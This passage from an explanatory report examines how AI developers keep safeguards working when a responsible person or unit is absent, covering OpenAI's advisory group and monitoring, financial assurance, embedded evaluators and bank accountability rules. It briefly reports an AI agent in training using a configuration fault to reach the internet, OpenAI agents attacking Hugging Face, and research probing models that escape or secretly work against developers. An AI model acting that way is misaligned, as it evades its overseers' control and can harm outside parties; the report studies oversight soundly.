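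The threat of closure may not be enough to make companies prepare. The British pharmacy regulator, GPhC (2026), has proposed succession and contingency plans for superintendent pharmacists, who are responsible for a whole pharmacy business. The plans would have to allow an immediate replacement if a superintendent leaves at short notice or goes on long sick leave, so that the business can keep operating lawfully. The proposal suggests that the regulator does not think the threat of closure is enough on its own.

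A company that loses money every hour work is stopped will also be tempted to appoint anyone with the right title. US reactor rules make this harder by requiring recent practice. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a power reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep a licence active. Someone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to the role. A developer could similarly accept a release signature only from someone who had worked on that type of safety test in the past three months. British rules limit how much one person can oversee, allowing a responsible pharmacist to take charge of only one pharmacy at a time. An equivalent rule for developers would prevent one executive from being the named owner of nine safeguards.

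The most serious objection is that stopping can do harm. A rule against releasing anything without the head's signature would delay an urgent repair to her misuse filter. The accountability agreement sketched earlier avoids this by letting the incident lead tighten the filter without her. Similarly, under Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules in the eCFR, the company running a nuclear plant may depart from its licence in an emergency when immediate action is needed to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the licence is apparent. Even then, a licensed operator has to approve the action, so the plant still needs somebody qualified in the building.

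## Giving the duty to a group instead of one person

A company can avoid depending on one qualified person by giving the decision to a committee from the start. If a member falls ill or resigns, the others remember how they decided last time and already have the authority to act, so nobody has to declare an absence or activate a plan.

OpenAI has published many of the rules for its Safety Advisory Group. Under those rules the group can keep working without any particular member, but the company can also go ahead without the group.

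### What a group adds

A group can retain knowledge that could be lost with a sole owner. If five people review every release, all five have read the test results for the last model and heard the argument about where to set the misuse filter's threshold, which a sole owner might never have written down. Similarly, colleagues who have sat through ten of a biologist's assessments can often tell whether her successor's is careful, even if none of them could write one.

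Staggered terms preserve some of this memory. If six members serve two-year terms and three terms end each year, every newcomer joins three people with a year's experience. The group can lose as much knowledge as a company whose only expert leaves if all six terms end on the same day.

A group also handles conflicts of interest better than one person does. A member whose bonus depends on the release can leave the room while the others decide, so nobody has to find a stand-in. Leaving the room helps less when every member holds shares in the company or reports to the executive who wants the release. Each member may also assume that someone else has read the difficult appendix, a risk psychologists have studied in experiments on diffusion of responsibility.

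### How OpenAI's group reaches a recommendation

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI described the advisory group at the time as a team of safety leaders from across the company. A release covered by the framework goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
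2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for deeper research first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those measures work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends the release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.
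5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person whom the chief executive designates.

The group also decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. Any employee may propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and the group settles disagreements about whether to do so, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

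Under Appendix B of the framework, leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them to keep knowledge in the group. Leadership also appoints the chair, a role OpenAI expects to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Appendix B gives no role to the Head of Preparedness, a post OpenAI was advertising in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Absences are unlikely to stop the group from acting, because the chair can issue a recommendation in its name even if four members are away, though the chair would then be acting alone. Appendix B sets no minimum number of members and mentions no alternates or deputy chair. It doesn't stagger the terms either, so leadership could replace everyone at once.

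The group also relies on reports that other staff write. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this, but does not dispute that separate senior staff now lead the work on biological risk and on cyber risk. TNW notes that this could improve the analysis by putting it closer to the engineers. It could also leave gaps between subjects, and a group whose own members had not changed would have to notice those gaps from the reports alone.

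A standing group also does not guarantee that someone finishes a job on time. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI expected to update it before having a model at the "Critical" level, the higher of its two danger thresholds. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced eleven days later that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. The framework makes the group responsible for overseeing the framework's design, but gives no individual a deadline for rewriting it.

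### Decisions without the group

Appendix B also states that leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, because the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging the debate. Work at OpenAI can therefore continue when the group is unavailable, divided or slow.

Such a clause is reasonable because the members are only advisers, and without it they could block a launch by failing to meet. Leadership may also need to withdraw a dangerous model before the group can assemble. And a chief executive who always makes the final decision can't later blame the group for it.

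But the clause also applies outside emergencies, and leadership can use it to approve a release without the group as well as to stop one. A stop rule holds up work while a post is empty, but an empty seat on OpenAI's group need not delay anything, and the people who would appoint someone to that seat may find the group inconvenient.

Version 2 still requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, the lower of its two thresholds. The group normally judges whether the safeguards are adequate. If leadership acts alone, it both judges the size of the risk and decides to accept it.

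An employee might notice that the group had made no recommendation, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning and lets employees request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. That employee could report a possible breach, but leadership could cite the filibuster clause in its defense. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its document for regulators, is similarly flexible. It promises a written justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by recommendations from the group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

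American rules for research on human subjects, in 45 CFR Part 46, handle the same problem differently. A university's officials may reject a study that its ethics board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not. If the board is unavailable, the study has to wait, and researchers often complain about the delay.

A developer could reduce the delay with a deadline. If the group had held the reports for ten working days without answering, the decision would pass to a committee of the board. The group then could not block a launch forever, and leadership would gain nothing by leaving seats empty. Leadership could always stop, postpone or restrict a release without the group.

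### The Board's power to reverse a decision

OpenAI already has a suitable committee, its Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent Board oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. OpenAI (2025) says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under Appendix B, it can also review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the Board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

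The directors' power to reverse a decision is a check on a chief executive who ignores the advisory group, provided that they find out in time. Appendix B gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require leadership to tell it when a decision bypassed the group. The directors can prevent the harm if they act before a launch. If they reverse the decision a day after the launch, OpenAI can withdraw the model from its own service but cannot take back answers that users have already received.

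OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the roles of both bodies more loosely. It says the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the Board committee, whereas Version 2 makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. The wording may be looser simply because the post also covers research and internal use, where formally reviewing every determination would be impractical.

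### Urgent decisions and paged teams

Appendix B provides a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly. The group processes the report urgently, and its chair should coordinate with leadership on any immediate reaction. The appendix sets no response time and does not name anyone to act if the chair cannot be reached.

OpenAI's newer rules for monitoring models in research are much more precise. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in its monitoring system. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the filibuster clause, by contrast, a release can go ahead without an answer from the group.

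An incident on September 20, 2026 suggests that paging several teams does not guarantee a fast response. 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's account, reports that an AI agent in training used a configuration fault to reach the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Reaching the internet looks like the kind of breach the 30-minute rule is for, although it is unclear whether this alert had the highest priority. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

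OpenAI has since described a central control system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The output also stops if the control system fails. This makes a pause easy to carry out, but someone still has to order it. When three teams receive the same alert, it would help to have a rule that the first person to acknowledge it decides whether to order a pause, and keeps that duty until a named colleague accepts it.

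### The safety drills that OpenAI deprioritised

A company can find such problems beforehand by rehearsing. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* put the Preparedness team in charge of safety drills, alongside the advisory group's fast track for emergencies. Version 2 "deprioritized" the drills. OpenAI said it was shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming, in which people or models attack the safeguards to find weaknesses, and to assessing how well the safeguards work.

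Red-teaming a filter does not test whether the chair answers the phone, which an occasional exercise can check. Red-teaming does have the advantage that it can run every day and test a filter against thousands of attacks. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research environment.

An afternoon drill could test whether the group can still act when some members are unavailable. The organiser might announce that the chair is unreachable and that two members resigned this morning, then send the remaining members a realistic report about a model already in use. Observers would record who requests the fast track, how long the members take to open the test results, whether the chief executive's designated substitute knows they have that role, and whether anyone is willing to pause a service with paying customers. If leadership decides without the group during the exercise,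 the directors can see how they would have found out.

### Quorums, alternates and minimum membership

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a group can make a valid decision. It stops a single member from acting in everyone's name, but it can also leave the group unable to act when too few members are available.

Suppose that each of five members is unavailable on 10% of days and that their absences are unrelated. If any three can decide, the group cannot decide when two or fewer are available. The probability of this on a given day is 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%. Other rules for how many members must take part give very different results.

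| Who must take part | Days on which nobody can decide |
|---|---|
| A single owner with no stand-in | 10% |
| Any three of five members | 0.9% |
| Three of five, including the only biologist | 10.3% |
| Three of five, including the biologist or her alternate | 1.4% |
| All five members | 41% |

The group's advantage almost disappears when one member is indispensable. But a decision about a release that depends on biological risk does need a biologist, because a quorum of three lawyers couldn't assess that risk. Appointing an alternate in advance to take an absent member's seat solves most of the problem. The figures are for an alternate who is as reliable as the biologist.

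American research rules require an ethics board to have at least five members. A majority must attend its full meetings, including at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. A member with a conflicting interest may give the board information but may not otherwise take part in the review. Older operating limits for American reactors typically allowed alternates on the plant's safety review committee, but no more than two could vote at once. This prevented the senior members from sending deputies to every meeting.

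A minimum membership rule addresses vacant seats rather than absent members. The US National Labor Relations Board, which normally has five members, expected to lose some of them at the end of 2007 and delegated its powers to a group of three. One of the three left within days, and the other two decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that two members had no authority to do so. If a developer's depleted group kept approving models for two years, the results would be harder to undo than the Board's decisions.

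Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public contains a minimum-membership clause for a different purpose. The founders' control of the company ends if the number of founders remaining stays below three for 90 days. Anthropic has seven founders, so four could leave without any effect, and the departure of a fifth would start the 90-day period. The clause prevents one or two remaining founders from keeping control permanently, and the delay avoids an abrupt change when someone leaves.

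A safety group could copy this structure, but letting one or two remaining members keep full power for 90 days would be far too generous. It would be safer if a group that fell below its minimum immediately lost the power to approve releases but kept the power to refuse them. If leadership had not filled the seats within, say, 30 days, the board's safety committee would take over the group's decisions and could appoint members itself.

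### Review bodies at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Other developers have published less about how their review bodies work. Under its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind would submit plans for handling a dangerous capability to corporate governance bodies for approval. Examples included its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Having several councils could help if one cannot meet. But the framework did not specify which bodies had to approve a given plan, so a manager in a hurry might choose the most sympathetic ones.

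Meta's framework of the same month had reviewers from several disciplines examine the remaining risk as needed. A leadership team then approved the release, asked for more testing or required more safeguards. At Microsoft, as at OpenAI, experts advise and executives or their delegates decide. None of these frameworks sets a quorum, but OpenAI's is more informative because it specifies who appoints the group, how long members serve and who can overrule them.

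### The hospital case with a five-member group

Suppose the developer in the invented case had copied Appendix B, and its head of biological-misuse safeguards was one of five members of an advisory group. If she went into hospital on Tuesday, the chair could ask the other three members to read the test results on Wednesday and send the chief executive a recommendation that evening. None of the three is a biologist, and the rules would not require the chair to find one.

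If the sick head were also the chair, the chief executive could appoint a new chair, even the head of product. Or the chief executive could approve the release on Thursday without any recommendation. The board might reverse the decision on Friday, but users would already have had the model for a day.

Under better rules, approval would require three members, including a biosecurity specialist or their alternate. The head of product could answer questions but not vote. Any member could delay the release for up to five working days, and then the group would have to vote. The chair would call the alternate on Tuesday afternoon. An alternate who had received the same papers as the head every month might be ready by the following Monday, delaying the launch by a few days.

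A group is no faster than a well-prepared individual stand-in. It is more useful if the head never comes back, because four people who know the history of the safeguards remain and can help choose and train her successor.

The incident lead on shift should keep responsibility for the suspicious accounts, because the users could continue asking about the pathogen while a group of five tried to schedule a meeting. If nobody blocks the accounts overnight, the group can review why at its next meeting.

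## Funds and outside parties that remain when the responsible unit is gone

Management can quickly disband a five-member safety group, along with its alternates and its budget. A duty lasts only as long as someone funds it and someone performs it, so one approach puts part of the money, and sometimes part of the expertise, beyond the owner's or the company's control. Internal promises of resources are weaker because the company still controls what it has promised. For example, the EU code requires management to oversee the resources for safety work, and Anthropic's officer must check that the company's policy gets enough resources.

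US law has long required operators of nuclear reactors and hazardous-waste sites to show, while they are still earning money, that they can pay for the clean-up later. This is called financial assurance.

### Decommissioning funds for reactors

A closed reactor earns nothing and costs hundreds of millions of dollars to dismantle. Under the 2025 text of 10 CFR 50.75, an NRC rule, the owner usually builds up the money in advance:

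1. The rule sets a minimum amount for each reactor, based on its type and size.
2. The owner pays into a trust over the plant's working life. Where a state regulates electricity prices, customers supply the money through their bills.
3. A trustee, typically a bank, holds the fund in an account separate from the owner's assets and outside its administrative control.
4. The owner reports the balance to the NRC every two years, and every year as closure approaches.
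5. After the shutdown, the owner draws on the fund in stages to pay for the work.

For a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, the minimum decommissioning fund starts at $105 million in 1986 dollars. The owner multiplies this by 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste as multiples of their 1986 levels. For example, if these are 3.5, 3 and 13, the multiplier is 2.275 + 0.39 + 2.86 = 5.525, and the minimum is about $580 million. The owner may spend 3% of that, about $17 million, on planning. It may spend another 20%, $116 million, once it has certified the shutdown and the NRC has had its decommissioning plan for 90 days. It must submit a detailed cost estimate for the site before it can use the remaining $447 million or so.

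The fund does not have to be full while the plant is running, because the owner may count on investment returns of up to 2% a year above inflation. Twenty years before closure, $390 million would be enough, since 390 × 1.02²⁰ ≈ 580. This makes the scheme affordable, but market losses can leave the fund short. In June 2009, after the financial crisis had shrunk many of the funds, the NRC contacted 18 nuclear plants about how they would make up the losses. An owner whose fund falls short can add cash, offer a parent company's guarantee or wait for the fund to recover, since the rules allow up to 60 years for decommissioning. Waiting would work poorly for a fund that had to keep a misuse filter running.

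The trust protects the money but does not provide workers to dismantle the reactor. The NRC does not do this work itself, so if the owner fails, another company has to take over the licence with the NRC's approval. Exelon arranged such a transfer while it was solvent, passing the licence and decommissioning fund for its closed Zion plant in Illinois to a subsidiary of EnergySolutions, a nuclear waste specialist, in 2010.

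### Guarantees and standby trusts for hazardous waste

Operators of hazardous-waste sites can avoid setting aside cash for decades by buying a guarantee. Under 40 CFR 264.143, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, one option is a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the operator does not close the site properly. The operator must also set up a standby trust, a nearly empty account with a trustee, to receive the bank's money. Without the trust, a payment to the government might go into the general budget instead of toward closing the site.

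The letter of credit renews automatically each year unless the bank gives 120 days' notice. The operator then has 90 days to arrange a replacement. If it does not, the EPA can draw the full amount into the trust before the letter expires, even if nothing has gone wrong at the site, so the site can stay covered when the operator's credit is failing.

| | Reactor trust | Letter of credit with a standby trust |
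|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Owner, often with customers' money | Operator pays the bank's fee; the bank pays if the operator defaults |
| Who holds the money | Trustee | The bank until a default, then a trustee |
| What releases it | Shutdown, followed by planning and cost documents | Failure to close the site properly, or to replace an expiring guarantee |
| Who does the work if the operator fails | A new licence holder, if one comes forward | Contractors whom the trustee pays on the EPA's instructions |

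Another option is a performance bond, which comes closer to naming a stand-in because the company that issues it must either close the site itself or pay the money into the standby trust.

The EPA also sets useful rules for estimating the cost. The operator must assume that it will hire an outside contractor and that closure will happen at the most expensive point in the site's life. An AI developer that estimated its monitoring costs this way would budget for outside analysts to replace its own at a time when its models needed the most monitoring.

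Even so, a guarantee can be far too small. Exide, a battery company, ran a lead recycling plant in Vernon, near Los Angeles, under California's version of these rules. Its guarantees were for closing the plant, but lead had also contaminated the soil around thousands of homes. In 2016 California approved $176.6 million of public money for testing and clean-up in the neighbourhood. In October 2020 a bankruptcy court let Exide abandon the site, which left taxpayers with most of the bill.

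### OpenAI's promise of computing power

AI safety research needs specialised chips as well as money, and the best-known promise to reserve chips for it had no trustee. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), OpenAI announced a team that would work out within four years how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment research, would lead the team. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

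OpenAI dedicated computing power over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." It did not promise a fifth of its chips to the new team, which it called its main bet, and it expected many other teams to contribute. The announcement set no yearly amount.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing in July 2023, used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that. Over four years it would use 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. The pledge of 20% of the secured computing, or 20 units, would be only 1.3% of that total, and OpenAI could keep it even if it used no computing for alignment until the final year.

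The team did not last a year. Sutskever had voted with the board to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever seemed to disappear, Goldman (2024) writes in Fortune. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. According to a report carried by OODA Loop, a team member said leaders had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised computing, which blocked the team's work. Several other members resigned the same week.

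OpenAI then dissolved the team. A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received the pledged computing power, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Quartz's summary of that report adds that the team's total never came close to 20% and that it also got much less of the company's regular computing budget. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

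OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation, telling Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over as scientific lead for alignment but left for Anthropic that August. The same month, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) relayed a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz about the computing pledge.

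The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the low percentage. A share of 1–2% could be consistent with a literal reading of the pledge, which had more than three years left when the team closed. But it is hard to see why a company that meant to keep the promise would repeatedly refuse requests from the team it had called its main bet. The sources were anonymous, though, and former members of a disbanded team may not be neutral.

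### What a protected budget would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had instead promised a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter and given a board committee control over them. Research leaders who wanted the chips for a product would have had to ask the directors. The team could have planned long experiments, and the directors would have had a record of each refusal. When the team closed, the hours would still have been available for alignment work by another group at OpenAI or by researchers elsewhere.

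The committee could not have made Sutskever and Leike stay. Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities, and computing was only one part of that. A budget also would not have given the team any say over releases. Outside researchers with plenty of computing time would still have needed OpenAI's permission to study its unreleased models, and it takes months to assemble a group that can use such a budget well.

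A protected budget also leaves chips idle when the team cannot yet use them, and its fixed purpose can go out of date. OpenAI said at the start that it expected the team's research priorities to evolve substantially. The committee could lend out unused chip hours if the borrower had to return the same number on request.

A budget for a continuous duty, such as reviewing alerts, would be easier to justify because the need is predictable. The Superalignment team did research, so closing it did not immediately turn off a filter. If the hypothetical developer abolished its biological-misuse unit, unread alerts would start to accumulate within hours, and money would help only if someone was ready to read them.

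### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside experts now work inside both companies, but under the published terms none of them can take over a safeguard when its owner is missing. They can investigate, report and complain to people with the authority to act.

Anthropic's arrangement gives outside evaluators more access. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, committed in September 2026 to hosting evaluators who would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They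 cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A METR employee would therefore have a good chance of noticing if the post of Responsible Scaling Officer had been vacant for months. METR could publish that fact, and Anthropic would have little basis for claiming that the vacancy was a trade secret.

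Redaction is a bigger problem for technical findings. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others speed up AI development. McCandlish also said that the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

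OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. Under *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, 2026, the engagements are pilots:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
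- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to judge its models' alignment.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training and help OpenAI's researchers to fix problems.

Goodfire comes closest to doing safety work itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. But Goodfire is not answerable for a model because it helps debug it, and OpenAI's researchers still decide what to change.

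Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) points out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An empty seat on the Safety Advisory Group could therefore fall outside all of their assignments. The assessors might still hear of it from staff, but OpenAI restricts those conversations. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. They also say that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

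Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* includes the provision most useful when an owner is missing. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, including anything OpenAI removes from the public report, and can also raise concerns there directly. The committee can delay a release, so an outsider's warning could reach people able to act on it even if the internal owner had left. However, OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests and approves the staff Transluce sends. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this much control is incompatible with an independent investigation.

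The same doubt applies to Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic published its terms a month later. The ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism, but not the part about revocable authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner can report an unfilled risk post to an agency that can issue orders, but METR has no such agency behind it.

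If evaluators controlled a safeguard, they would soon be assessing their own decisions. There are also too few of them. Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people, so METR's six staff at Anthropic could barely run a single monitoring desk. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site in total and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people, according to Mother Jones.

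On Tuesday morning at the hypothetical developer, an embedded evaluator might see the unanswered alert and phone the incident lead, which would be very useful if nobody else had noticed it. The incident lead would still decide whether to block the accounts. To cover the work after a unit closes, the developer would need a second outside firm with a standby contract to do it, much like the company behind a performance bond. The evaluator would check how well that firm did the work.

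### If the developer runs out of money

The effect of a developer's bankruptcy on a model depends on who has a copy. If the developer runs the model only on its own servers, the service may stop when nobody pays for them, and all users would lose access, including those suspected of misuse. The model's weights, the files of numbers that make it work, would still be stored and may be the company's most valuable asset. If the company has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users could already remove the safeguards while the developer was solvent. In that case, insolvency mainly ends the updates, the warnings and the help for people who want to keep the safeguards working.

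Private weights may be most at risk in the weeks before a sale. A company in Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising under court protection, can keep serving customers while its best engineers leave for other jobs. Federal law requires it to obey state law while it operates, so a California developer should still follow its safety framework. But its creditors want the highest price for the assets and see the monitoring team as an expense. A buyer might also want the weights but not the staff who know how to protect them.

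Courts can put public safety ahead of creditors, but only within limits. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. Exide was still allowed to abandon its plant because the judge did not find an imminent and identifiable harm. A developer's creditors could likewise argue that a disk of model weights poses no such harm, because the danger depends on what a thief might do with the weights.

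Existing proposals on AI and insolvency mostly concern compensation. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), recommends compulsory liability insurance, partly because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. This insurance pays victims after the harm and would not by itself pay an analyst to read alerts during a bankruptcy, although an insurer might require the developer to arrange for someone else to take over safety duties before selling it the policy.

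Software escrow and bankruptcy ombudsmen could both be adapted for AI developers that fail. In a software escrow, a supplier leaves its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to customers if the supplier fails. A developer could deposit the filter's settings, test results and operating instructions in the same way, though depositing the weights would create another copy to steal. American bankruptcy courts can appoint an ombudsman to advise on the sale of customers' personal data, as one did for the genetic-testing company 23andMe in 2025. Congress could create a similar role for dangerous models, so that the judge hears from someone other than creditors about whether a buyer could protect the weights.

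In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment does not settle who would guard or destroy the files afterwards.

For the invented developer, an orderly shutdown might be fairly cheap to guarantee. If it needs two people on duty at all times for three months, one to monitor misuse and one to protect the weights, that takes 2 × 4.2 = 8.4 full-time staff. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, they would cost 8.4 × 0.25 × $400,000 = $840,000, plus the bills for servers and storage. A bank could guarantee that sum through a standby trust, which would release the money if the developer filed for bankruptcy or closed the misuse unit without naming another owner.

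Finding the 8.4 people would be harder. The developer would have to contract with an outside security firm in advance, let the firm's staff practise on the real systems, and give them a right of access that creditors could not easily cancel. The trustee would also need written authority to close the service if the firm could not provide enough qualified staff.

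## Whether naming one person makes safeguards better kept

Standby money and outside contractors can keep a safeguard running after its owner leaves, but they are expensive. How much cover is worth buying depends partly on how much difference it makes to have a named owner. A company has to replace an analyst who reads alerts, whatever her title. It is less clear that anything is lost when the same analysts keep reading the alerts but no one person is accountable for the work. A team can manage without an official owner for a few months if naming one changes little, but if it changes a lot, the safeguard weakens during the vacancy even when all the work is still staffed.

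In 2013, the parliamentary commission that proposed the British regime for senior bank managers complained that bankers had hidden behind collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the fullest official attempt to find out whether the regime works, repeats the phrase.

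### What banks and regulators think of the regime

In early 2020 the PRA sent a questionnaire to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. One part was for the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm, and the other was for the unit that ran it. Among the managers, 94% said the regime had meaningfully changed behaviour across the industry for the better, as did 96% of the units. Fewer managers, 83%, reported an improvement in what they could see for themselves, which was their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

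The answers on continuity are more useful here. About 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers, and 61% said it had improved succession planning. A document written to settle who is to blame also seems to help a successor understand what she has taken over. Naming one person would have that benefit even if it didn't make any owner more careful.

The respondents' job was to run the regime. They were also writing to their own regulator, the PRA, which itself advised some caution for that reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 PRA-regulated firms. That seems the smaller problem, because compliance departments in a sample ten times as large would have had the same reasons to answer favourably.

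The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked ordinary bank staff whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Staff had less reason to give flattering answers, but the mix of employees surveyed changed over those years, and the survey had no comparison group outside the regime.

Later official reviews have mostly collected more opinions. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) summarises 83 responses to a call for evidence, many from financial firms and their trade bodies. Over two thirds thought the regime had met its aims. In April 2026 the PRA said the regime was "widely regarded" as having made firms safer.

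Independent researchers are less positive. Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had implemented the regime or were subject to it. All seemed to agree that record-keeping and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about whether culture and professionalism had. Some of the effect may also have worn off, as interviewees thought firms had made an intense effort in 2016 and regulators had since turned their attention elsewhere. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, had already concluded that the regime was sound in principle but was falling short in practice.

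There is much less data on people's conduct than on their opinions. The PRA counted nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018 after which firms cut a responsible person's variable pay, but it could not confirm that the regime had increased such cuts. Over about four and a half years, firms notified it of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, out of some 7,850 senior posts. Either the managers behaved very well or firms were slow to report them. The PRA thought the number modest and proposed reminding firms of their duty to report.

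The PRA's evaluation does not compare trends in complaints or rule-breaking inside and outside the regime, so it cannot separate the effect of naming managers from the effects of new pay rules or bankers' memories of 2008. Regulators could have made this comparison for almost four years, because banks joined the regime in March 2016 and about 48,000 smaller financial firms joined only in December 2019, according to figures the FCA released in 2020.

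### Few managers are punished

The FCA has published no current count of cases against senior managers under the regime. Its enforcement figures for 2025/26 show 127 open operations covering 218 individuals, and fines on 18 individuals totalling about £7 million, but do not list senior managers separately. An FCA reply to a freedom-of-information request, with figures that run into 2024, shows 23 open investigations into senior managers. Of the 30 it had closed since the start of 2022, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. Newer FCA data reported by Ashurst, a law firm, show that the regulator later opened cases against 45 individuals, of whom seven were senior managers, including three chief executives.

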